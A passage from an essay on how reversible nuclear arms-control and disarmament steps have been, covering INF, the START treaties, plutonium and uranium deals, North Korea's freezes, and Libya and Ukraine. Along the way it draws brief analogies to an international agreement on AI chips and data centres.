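The inspections ended on 31 May 2001 (State Department, *Fact Sheet*, 2001), but the ban had no end date, so each country then had to rely mainly on satellites and intelligence to check the other's compliance. Washington later accused Russia of developing a new ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range, which Russia denied. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2019).

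Destroying the old missiles could not prevent this because Russia did not need them back. The treaty had never covered missiles launched from ships or aircraft, so engineers in both countries had kept working on weapons of similar range. The SS-20 was also a 1970s design, and most of the destroyed missiles would have been obsolete by 2019.

The effect of destroying weapons therefore lasts roughly as long as the weapons would have remained usable. After that, the agreement depends on the ban on replacements and on the inspectors who enforce it. AI chips wear out much faster than missiles, so an agreement to destroy them would reach this stage sooner. Its inspections should last as long as the ban.

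### Launchers, missiles and warheads

START, the 1991 treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, counted every launcher as holding a missile with a fixed number of warheads until the owner destroyed the launcher in an approved way. The United States had emptied 50 silos by 2005 but had not demolished them, so they still counted. Four submarines that the Navy had converted to carry conventional cruise missiles also counted. With 24 tubes each and eight warheads counted per missile, the submarines added 768 nuclear warheads to the American total, though they no longer carried any.

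START was less strict about the missiles themselves. *Article-by-Article Analysis*, also hosted by FAS, explains that the treaty had no elimination procedure for submarine-launched missiles or non-mobile land-based missiles because it did not limit how many of them a country could keep in storage. The treaty also did not require countries to destroy any warheads.

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 dropped the elimination rules. It limited each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads, and a country could meet that limit by taking warheads off missiles and putting them in storage. The limit applied only on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. Unlike the Russian total, the American total included weapons stored near bombers at their bases.

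New START replaced the Moscow Treaty in February 2011, before the earlier treaty's deadline for reductions. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the last limit was meant to prevent breakout by stopping either side from keeping many empty launchers. But the treaty also made it easier to remove launchers from the count.

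| Item | START (1991) | Moscow Treaty (2002) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | Dig out to 8 metres or blow up to 6 metres | No rule | The same, or fill with rubble and gravel, or use another method |
| Submarine launch tubes | Cut the missile section out of the submarine | No rule | Disable individual tubes, for example by removing hatches and gas generators |
| Heavy bomber | Cut up the aircraft, or modify it so that it cannot carry nuclear weapons | No rule | Make a single cut, or modify it by a method the owner may choose |
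| Warheads taken off missiles | Owner may keep them | Owner may keep them | Owner may keep them |

The looser rules were cheaper for both countries and let the United States fill its empty silos with gravel instead of blowing them up. The Moscow Treaty was not an obvious failure. When New START took effect, the United States declared 1,800 deployed warheads and Russia 1,537, under counting rules somewhat different from the Moscow Treaty's. Both countries had made large reductions that they could have reversed, which fits Ford's argument that governments cut more readily when they can keep a reserve.

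### The dispute over bombers and launch tubes

To meet the limit of 800, the United States disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines and made 41 B-52H bombers non-nuclear. On the submarines, crews removed the gas generators that eject the missiles and bolted the tube covers shut. According to a Russian description quoted in TWZ's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*, crews converted the bombers by removing a switch that enables nuclear weapons, fitting a plate to block its return, removing connectors and capping the wiring.

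In February 2018, when the limits took effect, Russia said it could not confirm that the changes to 56 US missile tubes and 41 bombers permanently ruled out nuclear use. The United States had declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers a few months earlier. If the changed tubes and bombers had still counted, its total would have been 897. At START's rate of eight warheads per Trident missile, missiles in the 56 tubes alone could have carried 448 warheads.

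The treaty text favoured the Americans. It required them to make the launchers incapable of firing missiles, but not to make the change permanent. Russia could ask for a demonstration of the method but had no right to reject it. *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023) reports that Washington had held such demonstrations and had said Russia could examine the converted weapons.

Russia had the stronger technical argument, at least about the bombers. The Air Force estimated in 2024 that restoring nuclear weapons to some B-52s would cost $4.5 million (Albon, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*, 2024). That December, Congress authorised but did not require the Air Force to do so once New START ended. TWZ notes that people disagree about the cost and complexity, and that it is unclear how much work the submarine tubes would need.

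A conversion that is easy to undo can still be safe if the other side keeps checking it. But the two countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let American inspectors return. It also complained that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States, which Washington denied. Neither country checked the tubes and bombers on site during the last years of the treaty.

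The dispute over conversions probably did not cause the treaty's breakdown. In 2019 the Russian ambassador said Moscow would not discuss an extension until Washington addressed the conversions, yet in 2021 Russia agreed to extend the treaty for five years. In February 2023, the month it suspended the treaty, Russia accused the United States of "material breach" over the conversions. The analyst Andrey Baklitskiy, whom Bugos quotes, called the suspension "a political decision" that reflected bad relations. But the vague rules on conversion gave Russia a legal complaint it could raise when it chose. An AI agreement that required states to "disable" data centres without saying how would give them the same opportunity.

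Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits. According to the State Department (2025), the United States responded by withholding data starting in March 2023 and notifications starting in June. The United States still continued to eliminate missiles by the treaty's methods in 2024.

### Burning or burying plutonium

In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of surplus weapons plutonium. The combined 68 tonnes was enough for about 17,000 warheads, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Russia formally withdraws from the Protocol for the elimination of military plutonium*. Under a 2010 amendment, both countries would turn the plutonium into reactor fuel. A reactor converts some of it into isotopes that weapons designers do not want and leaves the rest inside intensely radioactive spent fuel.

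The United States chose to mix its plutonium with inert material and bury it deep underground in New Mexico instead of finishing its costly fuel plant. Putin objected in 2016 that this would preserve a "return potential", because the United States could dig up the mixture and extract plutonium still suitable for weapons.

He was right about the chemistry, but the difference between the two methods was smaller than he implied. Digging up the plutonium and separating it would take time and money, and other countries would have a good chance of noticing. Turning plutonium into reactor fuel is not strictly irreversible either, since a reprocessing plant can recover plutonium from the fuel. Russia also planned to use fast reactors, which can produce new plutonium. The United States kept so much other plutonium for its arsenal that it had little reason to recover this batch.

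Russia had a stronger complaint about procedure. The agreement allowed other disposal methods only if both countries consented in writing, and the United States had changed its method on its own. Russia suspended the agreement in October 2016. *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025), from IPFM, an international panel of independent nuclear experts, attributes the suspension largely to this dispute. But Russia's official reason was "unfriendly actions of the United States". RFE/RL's *Putin Signs Law Suspending U.S.-Russian Plutonium Agreement* reports that the law that followed set preconditions for resuming the agreement, including an end to American sanctions. A better disposal method alone would therefore not have satisfied Russia.

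Putin signed the law ending Russia's participation on 27 October 2025. Its text, in IPFM's *Law On Denunciation of the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025), gives no reason. The agreement may never have been legally in force, because Russia never officially published the law that ratified it, although the Padova centre dates its entry into force to July 2011. A 2016 presidential decree still appears to bar Russia from using the plutonium in weapons. Putin could revoke that decree in a day by issuing another, whereas disposal of the plutonium would have taken years to undo.

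New START left the method of conversion largely to the owner, and Russia distrusted the result, while the plutonium agreement specified a method so expensive that the United States abandoned it. The INF protocol handled this better by listing exact procedures while letting the two sides agree on different ones "to achieve the same result". An AI agreement could likewise define what a disabled data centre must be unable to do, list a few accepted ways of achieving that, and require the other side's consent to any new one.

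### Uranium sold as fuel

A separate deal on uranium was far more successful. In 1993 Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons and sell it to the United States as fuel for power stations. Russian plants diluted the uranium under American monitoring, and the American buyer paid for shipments after they arrived. The last shipment reached the United States in December 2013.

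The arrangement resembled the exchange in slices, with 500 tonnes spread over 20 years at an average of 25 tonnes a year. If the buyer stopped paying, Russia could stop shipping and would lose at most the payment for fuel already on its way. The buyer would likewise stop paying if shipments stopped.

Once a shipment had arrived, Russia could not take it back. Dilution alone would have been a weaker guarantee, because Russia's enrichment plants could have returned the uranium to weapons grade. But Russia kept a large stock of other weapons uranium, so the deal limited its arsenal much less than one might expect from the figure of 500 tonnes.

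Commercial interest also helped the uranium deal, because Russia's nuclear industry needed money in the 1990s and American power companies needed fuel. Plutonium fuel costs more to make than ordinary uranium fuel, so the plutonium agreement depended on governments being willing to subsidize it for decades. The uranium deal has no close equivalent for AI chips, because a rival that bought the chips would gain the capability the seller was giving up.

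### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called the treaty "badly negotiated" and said he wanted a new one. Press reports described talks on a six-month voluntary extension, but a US official, quoted by RFE/RL, later said, "There is no such agreement." In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two countries were not discussing arms control and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

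Both countries could quickly add warheads to the missiles they already have, according to FAS's *The Aftermath*. The United States has 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos, each carrying one warhead but designed to carry three. Loading them fully would add 800 warheads, although some missiles would first need new parts. In July 2026 a Russian envoy, Gennady Gatilov, said that Washington had confirmed it was ready to use its "return potential" and re-equip some aircraft for nuclear weapons (Mamrov, *Гатилов*, 2026). Putin had used the phrase "return potential" about the buried plutonium.

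Both governments kept warheads in storage, so they could carry out a modest build-up quickly. Returning to the arsenals of 1990 would be much harder and slower because they had destroyed launchers. Each country would need thousands more warheads on its missiles and bombers, and many new missiles, submarines and aircraft to carry them.

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", but announced no limits (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). China has about 600 warheads and has traditionally refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Trump said that morning that Beijing had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing to do". Xi's own statement left out the usual demand that the two larger powers cut first (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk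 Reduction*, 2026).

The American government expects China to have 1,500 warheads by 2035, close to the number New START allowed the United States and Russia each. By then the three could negotiate as near equals, as Washington and Moscow did in 1987 after American missiles had arrived in Europe. But if a state expects better terms once it has caught up, it has a reason to build first and negotiate later. China has the same incentive with AI chips, since it is well behind the United States in computing power.

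## North Korea's freezes and disablement, 1994 to 2019

North Korea has twice stopped making plutonium as part of an agreement, and both times it started again. A third attempt at a deal failed in 2019. Most of the bargaining concerned a few buildings at Yongbyon, a nuclear site north of Pyongyang. A small reactor there turns some of the uranium in its fuel rods into plutonium, and a reprocessing plant dissolves the used rods to extract it. Another plant makes new rods. In normal operation the reactor produces about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb.

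| Round | What North Korea did | What the other side did | How long reversal took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–2002 | Froze the three plants, stopped building two larger reactors and admitted inspectors | Delivered fuel oil every year and began two power reactors | About eight weeks to restart the reactor |
| 2007–2009 | Shut the same plants, removed equipment, declared its plutonium and blew up a cooling tower | Delivered part of the promised oil and lifted two sets of American restrictions | About four months to extract more plutonium; the reactor stayed off until 2013 |
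| 2018–2019 | Stopped nuclear tests, blew up test tunnels and offered to dismantle Yongbyon | Suspended large military exercises but refused the sanctions relief | About three months to reopen one tunnel, nearly four years later |

### The Agreed Framework

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised the United States it would freeze and eventually dismantle its plutonium plants. In return, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, it was to receive two modern power reactors by 2003. It would also receive 150,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil by October 1995 and 500,000 tonnes a year after that until the first reactor was finished.

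The freeze and the oil came first. An American-led consortium would then build much of the first reactor but hold back its key nuclear parts until inspectors had established how much plutonium North Korea had made before the freeze. North Korea would start shipping out its used fuel when those parts began to arrive, and finish dismantling its old plants when both new reactors were complete.

This gave each side something to withhold until late in the deal. A power station is useless without its nuclear parts, and North Korea still had fuel it could turn into bombs. But the steps hardest to undo all depended on a construction project that ran years late. The consortium did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. By then the two governments had mostly exchanged oil for a freeze, and either could stop at any time.

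### Eight weeks to restart

In October 2002, American negotiators confronted North Korea with evidence of a secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. North Korean officials reportedly confirmed it, then denied it in public. The Bush administration declared a "material breach" and, with its partners in the consortium, stopped the next oil shipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (2013).

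The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) describes what happened next almost day by day. On 12 December North Korea wrote that it was lifting the freeze and asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras. The agency proposed a meeting of experts. Between 21 and 24 December North Korean staff cut the seals themselves, blocked the cameras, and told the inspectors that the reactor would restart within one to two months. On 27 December the government decided to send the inspectors home. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January, and by 6 February, eight weeks after the first letter, it had announced that the reactor was running.

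The used fuel was the more urgent danger. North Korea had removed about 8,000 rods from the reactor before the agreement, and they spent the freeze under seal in a pond at Yongbyon. They contained 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, perhaps enough for four to six weapons. The reactor would have needed four or five years to produce that much, but North Korea said it had reprocessed all the rods by June 2003. Model weights that a state keeps through a training pause pose the same problem.

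Other parts of the programme never recovered. When the freeze began, North Korea was building two much larger reactors. The CIA estimated that together they could have produced about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for some 45 bombs at 6 kilograms each. Nobody dismantled them, but by 2008 they had decayed so far that North Korea would have had to start again. One building in the fuel plant also deteriorated beyond use. As at the Nevada test site, neglect made a reversible halt partly irreversible. Still, both reactors had been years from completion in 1994, and North Korea, which soon suffered a famine, might never have finished them even without the freeze.

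### Disablement

The Six-Party Talks between China, Japan, North Korea, Russia, South Korea and the United States began in 2003. In the joint statement of the Six-Party Talks (2005), North Korea committed to abandoning its nuclear weapons and programmes, and the six governments agreed to proceed on the principle of "commitment for commitment, action for action". The talks then stalled, and North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006.

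North Korea shut down Yongbyon in July 2007, and inspectors returned. The Six-Party Talks' *Second-Phase Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (2007), agreed that October, set out the next exchange. North Korea would disable three plants at Yongbyon and declare all its nuclear programmes by the end of the year. In return, it would receive energy and other aid worth up to a million tonnes of fuel oil. The United States would move "in parallel" towards taking North Korea off the list of state sponsors of terrorism and ending trade restrictions under the Trading with the Enemy Act.

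Disablement meant damage that would delay a restart while the parties negotiated dismantlement. American officials wanted a delay of 12 months. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, inspected the work in February 2008, and his report is in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *North Korea and Its Nuclear Program* (2008).

At the fuel plant, workers had removed tanks, furnaces and lathes. At the reactor, they had cut cooling pipes, stripped the wooden interior from the cooling tower and begun to unload the fuel. At the reprocessing plant, they had cut two of the four steam lines and removed the machinery that brought in fuel rods and stripped their casing. They left the rest of the plant alone because it held highly radioactive waste that still needed treatment.

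All the removed equipment went into storage. Hecker thought that bending North Korea's unused fuel rods would add several months to the time needed to restart, and that selling them abroad would add about a year, but North Korea refused to do either. He estimated that restarting the whole complex would take 6 to 12 months as things stood, or 12 to 18 months if workers emptied the reactor and North Korea gave up the unused rods. The delay would also grow the longer the plants stood idle, because the inspectors barred maintenance.

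### Rods for oil

Unloading the reactor came close to an exchange in small instalments. North Korea had 8,000 rods to remove and could vary the pace, and an American radiation monitor recorded the rods as they came out. North Korea began at 80 a day but slowed to 30, complaining that only 200,000 tonnes of oil had arrived. At 30 a day, the job would last until late September instead of taking 100 days. Senate staff found that the deliveries were late, mainly because the supplying governments had administrative difficulties. In June 2008 North Korea said it had completed 80 per cent of the disablement steps and received 36 per cent of the energy aid.

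The other American concession, removal from the terrorism list, could not be made in stages. On 26 June 2008 North Korea handed over its declaration, which reportedly listed 37 kilograms of plutonium. President Bush announced the same day that he would lift the Trading with the Enemy Act restrictions, and told Congress that he intended to remove North Korea from the list. North Korea demolished the cooling tower the next day (38 North, *Remediation of Yongbyon*, 2019), and television crews filmed the demolition.

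The United States then said it would complete the delisting only after the parties agreed on how to verify the declaration. The October 2007 text had not mentioned this condition, so North Korea had some grounds for complaint. The Americans also had reason to insist on verification, since their estimates put the plutonium stock as high as 50 kilograms and investigators had found traces of highly enriched uranium on the documents North Korea supplied. In September North Korea moved equipment out of storage and threatened to start reprocessing.

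In October 2008 the United States and North Korea reached a spoken agreement on verification, and the United States took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. North Korea then denied having agreed to let inspectors take samples, which they needed to check past production. The United States had made its main concession in exchange for an unwritten promise, which was a poor trade. In principle it could have restored the listing quickly, but it waited until November 2017.

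### What disablement delayed

In April 2009, after the UN Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 25 April it said reprocessing had begun, although experts had expected a restart to take six to eight weeks. It later said it had finished reprocessing all 8,000 rods by the end of August, which would have yielded 7 to 8 kilograms of plutonium, about one weapon's worth.

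Unloading the fuel delayed a restart of the reactor, but it also brought North Korea closer to a bomb, because the rods have to come out before anyone can extract their plutonium. By April 2009, 6,400 rods were in the cooling pond. Hecker had suggested in 2008 that North Korea reprocess the fuel once more under inspection and ship out the plutonium. That would have meant briefly undoing some of the disablement, which was hard to defend politically, but it would have removed the material.

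The reactor itself stayed off for more than four years. In April 2013 North Korea announced that it would restart it, which experts estimated would take about six months. By late summer, satellite images showed signs of operation. Engineers used river water for cooling instead of rebuilding the cooling tower. The tower's demolition had been easy to see, but the tower was already an empty shell and the reactor could run without it. In an AI agreement, a government could likewise destroy a data centre's cooling plant on camera while keeping the chips in storage.

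By 2013 North Korea also depended less on plutonium. In November 2010 it had shown Hecker a new uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon with about 2,000 centrifuges. The plant could be adapted to make about 40 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs by the IAEA's usual measure. American intelligence agencies judged that North Korea could not have built it in less than 20 months without extensive earlier work, so some of that work must have taken place while American technicians were supervising disablement nearby under the 2007 action plan, which had left enrichment for later.

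North Korea agreed in February 2012 to suspend enrichment at Yongbyon under inspection. The deal collapsed after it attempted a satellite launch in April.

### Tunnels and the Hanoi summit

North Korea tested five more bombs between 2009 and 2017. In April 2018 its leader, Kim Jong Un, announced an end to nuclear and long-range missile tests, and on 24 May his government blew up tunnels at the Punggye-ri test site in front of foreign journalists. It invited no technical experts, so outsiders could not check how deep the damage went. In June President Trump met Kim in Singapore and suspended large military exercises with South Korea, a step he could also reverse at will.

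Work to reopen Tunnel 3 was visible by March 2022, and in June the IAEA reported signs that the tunnel was open. In November, according to Park of Asia Economy, the agency said that the road to Tunnel 4 had also been rebuilt. North Korea resumed long-range missile tests in 2022. It has not announced a nuclear test since 2017, even though the site is ready for one, so Kim's unverified pledge to halt nuclear tests has so far lasted longer than the damage to the tunnels.

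Damaged tunnels fell far short of the "complete, verifiable, irreversible" disarmament that American officials first demanded under the Bush administration. The Security Council adopted similar wording after the 2006 test. In 2018 the Trump administration insisted that North Korea disarm before it received significant sanctions relief. The demand was understandable, because North Korea had twice reversed its earlier steps. But it required the weaker state to give up its main protection first, in return for benefits that Washington could later withhold. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, held up Libya as the model. North Korean officials answered that they had seen what later happened in Libya, where the government was overthrown in 2011 after giving up its nuclear program.

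At Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle the plutonium and uranium plants at Yongbyon. In return, according to his foreign minister, he wanted relief from the civilian parts of five of the eleven UN sanctions resolutions. American officials replied that those five contained nearly all the sanctions that hurt. Trump asked for sites beyond Yongbyon, including a suspected enrichment plant elsewhere. Kim would not add them, and the summit ended early without an agreement.

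Both sides' concessions would have been fairly hard to reverse. Hecker had estimated in 2008 that North Korea would probably be unable to make plutonium for 5 to 10 years after dismantlement. A real dismantlement would also have had to deal with the workforce, and 38 North's *A How-To Guide for Disabling and Dismantling Yongbyon* (2019), published that month, recommended safeguards to keep the site's staff from moving to other parts of the weapons programme. For the United States, reimposing UN sanctions would have required a new Security Council vote, which China or Russia could veto, unless the relief came with a rule for restoring them automatically.

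The two governments mainly disagreed about how much of the programme Yongbyon represented. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, argues that a first step should stop enough plants, inside and outside Yongbyon, to prevent significant growth of the arsenal while talks continue. It also wants an initial declaration, since nobody can judge what share of the programme is on offer without knowing what else exists. North Korea had reason to fear that a declaration would give the Americans a list of targets. Dismantling Yongbyon in stages, with part of the sanctions relief tied to each stage, might have reduced the risk for both sides, but the two leaders never agreed on such a plan. Working-level talks broke down within a day that October.

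### Were the freezes worth their price?

The two agreements kept the reactor off for about ten years in all. It could have produced about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, so North Korea went without roughly 60 kilograms, more than the 30 to 50 kilograms it was thought to have in 2013. The first freeze probably also ended work on the two larger reactors. In return for that freeze, North Korea received about 3.6 million tonnes of oil, if deliveries kept to schedule. This was a reasonable exchange for a delay, since both the oil and the delay built up gradually and either side could stop the exchange.

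The oil could not be recovered, while North Korea kept its nuclear plants, fuel and experts. It was also working on enrichment during both agreements. With this experience in mind, American and South Korean officials in 2010 wanted to avoid what they called a "trap", in which North Korea negotiated at length without taking concrete steps to disarm.

Hecker blames Washington more than most American officials do. In the chapter summaries in Stanford University Press' *Table of Contents for Hinge Points*, his 2023 book with Elliot Serbin, he argues that North Korea pursued weapons and diplomacy at the same time, and that successive administrations misread this and missed chances to limit the weapons. He rejects the idea that North Korean violations defeated good-faith American diplomacy. Leon Sigal, in his review of *Hinge Points*, agrees that North Korea was willing to accept major limits in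 return for a fundamentally better relationship with the United States.

Hecker considers the end of the Agreed Framework the most important of these missed chances, according to Responsible Statecraft (2023), an American foreign policy magazine. He especially blames Bolton, then a State Department official, who had wanted to break up the agreement and saw the enrichment evidence as the "hammer" to do it.

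The Bush administration defended its response by saying that North Korea had cheated first, and the enrichment plant that North Korea revealed in 2010 makes that charge more credible. But the response increased the immediate danger. In 2002 the CIA thought an enrichment plant could be fully operational by mid-decade at the earliest, while the used fuel in the pond could be made into bombs within months. The administration could have protested, slowed the reactor project and continued the oil shipments while it investigated. Hecker's argument is persuasive on this point, although nobody can know how long North Korea would have kept the freeze.

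Hecker's account is weaker elsewhere. The summaries say that North Korea had no nuclear weapons in 2001, but Secretary of State Colin Powell said in December 2002 that it had possessed "a couple" for years. In 2008 Hecker thought that North Korea's leaders had decided to end plutonium production for good if the other governments kept their promises. He may have been right, but they could have stopped and still built uranium weapons. He also wrote then that stopping plutonium production mattered more than finding out exactly how far enrichment had gone, but less than three years later he saw the enrichment centrifuges himself.

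In slides for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2022), Hecker argues that North Korea's leaders might come to see that giving up their weapons is in their interest, and that it is counterproductive to say they never will. He does not claim that a better policy would certainly have disarmed the country.

### North Korea's position in 2026

North Korea now applies the word "irreversible" to its own arsenal. In June 2026 it called denuclearisation "an irreversibly finalised matter", meaning that the question was closed (Space War, *North Korea says nuclear status 'irreversible'*, 2026). In September its vice foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that its nuclear status was permanently fixed, physically and legally (The Korea Times, *Senior NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed*, 2026). In November its foreign minister rejected another call to disarm,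 this time from the G7 group of rich democracies (Jooheon Kim, NK News, *North Korea’s top diplomat denounces G7 for demanding denuclearization*, 2026).

North Korea is also expanding its enrichment plants. Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* (2026) describes a new building with room for up to 28 cascades (groups of linked centrifuges). The plant Hecker saw in 2010 had six, though those cascades may have been a different size. An annex at Kangson, near Pyongyang, also appears to have begun enriching uranium in January. By late October workers had finished the outside of a further extension at Yongbyon, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic arm, said in September that the old reactor and the reprocessing plant were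 still operating.

A new agreement would probably have to begin with a freeze, as in 1994, but the freeze would be harder to define. In 1994 inspectors already knew the main plants they had to seal. They have not been in the country since 2009 and now follow the programme through satellite images and other open sources, so North Korea would first have to tell them where its centrifuges are.

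## Libya and Ukraine: disarmament in return for promises

North Korean officials often cite Libya, which gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, eight years before its government fell. Many people now tell a similar story about Ukraine, which handed over the nuclear weapons on its soil. Russia had promised to respect Ukraine's borders but later invaded. Both countries gave up things they could not easily replace in return for promises that the other side could drop.

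### Libya's exchange

In March 2003 Libyan intelligence officials offered to negotiate with Britain about their country's weapons programmes, and the United States joined the secret talks. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Libya's Disarmament and Relations with the United States* cites a former White House official who said that Washington offered an "explicit quid pro quo" in which it would remove its sanctions if Libya verifiably dismantled the programmes. On 19 December Libya publicly renounced nuclear and chemical weapons, agreed to limit the range of its missiles and invited inspectors in. People still disagree about whether the invasion of Iraq or the years of sanctions did more to persuade Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi.

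| Period | What Libya gave up | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| January–February 2004 | Nuclear weapon designs, and about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment, including centrifuges and missile guidance sets | Lifted its travel ban and let companies negotiate over their old Libyan holdings |
| March–April 2004 | More than 3,300 empty chemical bombs and 13 kilograms of highly enriched uranium | Allowed most trade |
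| May–September 2004 | Further items; by September American officials called their checks "essentially complete" | Opened a diplomatic office, lifted most remaining sanctions and released frozen assets |
| May–July 2006 | Another 3 kilograms of highly enriched uranium | Restored full diplomatic relations and moved to take Libya off its list of terrorism sponsors |

Libya moved first at nearly every stage. William Burns, then the State Department's senior official for the Middle East, told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that "Libyan action, not promises or an artificial time line" would drive American policy (*Libya--Next Steps in U.S. Relations*, 2004). He described some of Libya's steps as irreversible and said Washington would reconsider its own steps if Libya backtracked. This arrangement protected the United States well but gave Libya almost no protection, because President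 Reagan had imposed many of the sanctions by executive order in 1986 and a later president could do so again in a day.

The two sides also had different ideas of what the United States owed beyond lifting sanctions. In 2007 Libya's ambassador in Washington told the Arms Control Association that his country would not be a model for others because "many promises were not met". By November 2009 Libya had little left to withhold except 5.2 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel, and it halted the flight that was to take the fuel to Russia. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam said Libya was "fed up" and had not received the military, nuclear and economic cooperation it expected, according to U.S. Embassy Tripoli's *Libyans Seek Renewed Commitment From U.S* (2009).

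This gave Libya little leverage. American experts had seen only one armed guard at the site, and the embassy warned that the fuel casks would start to leak within three months (The Moscow Times, 2010). Libya let the fuel go after a month. Saif al-Islam had also asked about the centrifuges, but American officials told him they had destroyed the machines and could not return them in their original form (Lewis, *On Spinning Libyan Centrifuges*).

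### The 2011 intervention

In February 2011 Gaddafi's forces attacked protesters, and a civil war began. Later that month the UN Security Council placed financial and travel restrictions on his officials. On 17 March it voted ten to none, with five abstentions, to authorise "all measures necessary" to protect civilians (Kellerhals (2011), in *U.N. Security Council Approves No-Fly Zone over Libya*). NATO aircraft then attacked Gaddafi's forces, and rebels killed him in October.

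Britain, which drafted the March resolution with France, had given Libya a written security assurance in June 2006. It promised to seek Security Council action if another state attacked Libya with chemical or biological weapons, and to help Libya strengthen its defences. The first promise did not cover conventional air strikes. Less than five years after making the second, Britain was bombing the forces it had offered to strengthen.

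On 22 March North Korea's state news agency called Libya's disarmament "a mode of aggression". Its statement, reproduced in *Libya's Lessons for North Korea* (Lewis, 2011), said the United States had used "sweet words" about security guarantees and better relations to disarm the country, and had then "swallowed it up by force". A State Department spokesman, quoted by The World (2016), said Libya's situation had "absolutely no connection" with its decision to disarm. He was probably right about NATO's motives, but North Korea's leaders cared more about whether NATO would have attacked a country with nuclear weapons.

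38 North's *Libyan Lessons for North Korea* (2011) predicted that anyone in Pyongyang who favoured disarmament would keep quiet from then on. In 2018 North Korea cited Libya five times in a statement that threw its first summit with President Trump into doubt, according to the History News Network's *Why North Korea Is Angered by 'Libya Model' in Nuclear Talks*.

### Warheads for reactor fuel

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left about 1,900 strategic (long-range) nuclear warheads and some 2,500 tactical (shorter-range) ones in Ukraine. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011) recounts that Russia took back all the tactical warheads in the first half of 1992, before anyone had agreed what Ukraine would get for them. Ukraine bargained harder over the strategic warheads. It wanted security guarantees, payment for the uranium in the warheads, and help with the cost of destroying missiles,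 silos and bombers.

A deal between Russia and Ukraine collapsed in September 1993, and the United States stepped in. Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) in Moscow. It calls for "simultaneous actions". Within ten months, Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads, and Russia would send Ukraine power-station fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. Ukrainian monitors would watch Russia dismantle the warheads, so Ukraine could be sure they would not be reused as weapons against it.

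Russia's atomic energy ministry had to pay for the fuel before any warheads moved, and it was short of money. The United States therefore paid Russia $60 million in advance for uranium it was already buying under the separate deal to dilute Russian weapons uranium. It also promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling.

The presidents put two commitments in private letters. Kravchuk promised to transfer every warhead by 1 June 1996, a date he wanted to keep from his parliament. Yeltsin promised compensation for the tactical warheads, a promise he did not want other former Soviet republics to hear about. Russia later agreed to write off between $400 million and $520 million of Ukrainian debt in return for the tactical warheads.

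In February Russia and Ukraine agreed on monthly schedules. Ukraine sent 60 warheads in March and began to receive fuel in April. At the statement's rate of half a tonne of uranium per warhead, Russia owed about 30 tonnes for the March shipment. If Russia had delivered nothing, Ukraine could have stopped after losing about 3 per cent of its strategic warheads. Both sides complained of minor delays. In May 1996 a quarrel over the debt threatened the last shipments, but they settled it. The final two trains left Ukraine on 31 May, a day before the deadline.

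### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine received its security assurances in Budapest on 5 December 1994, when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (United Nations, 1994), Russia, Britain and the United States reaffirm that they will respect Ukraine's borders and will not use force or economic coercion against it. If anyone attacks or threatens Ukraine with nuclear weapons, the three countries will seek help for it from the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. If a question arises about the commitments, the three countries and Ukraine "will consult". The memorandum sets no penalty for breaking the commitments and names nobody to decide whether a signatory has broken them.

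American officials had wanted the assurances to Ukraine to be this weak. Secretary of State James Baker agreed to them in 1992 only because they repeated promises the United States had already made elsewhere. Neither he nor his successors wanted a treaty that the Senate would have to approve, and American officials strongly objected when a Ukrainian negotiator proposed one in July 1993. They also insisted on the word "assurance" because "guarantee" suggested the kind of commitment the United States makes to its NATO allies. Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for both, so the Americans stated for the negotiating record that the word was to have the weaker meaning. Yet Yeltsin had promised Ukraine "full guarantees of security" at the signing of the Trilateral Statement, according to the White House's record, *Trilateral Meeting with President Boris Yeltsin of Russia on Security Issues*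 (1994).

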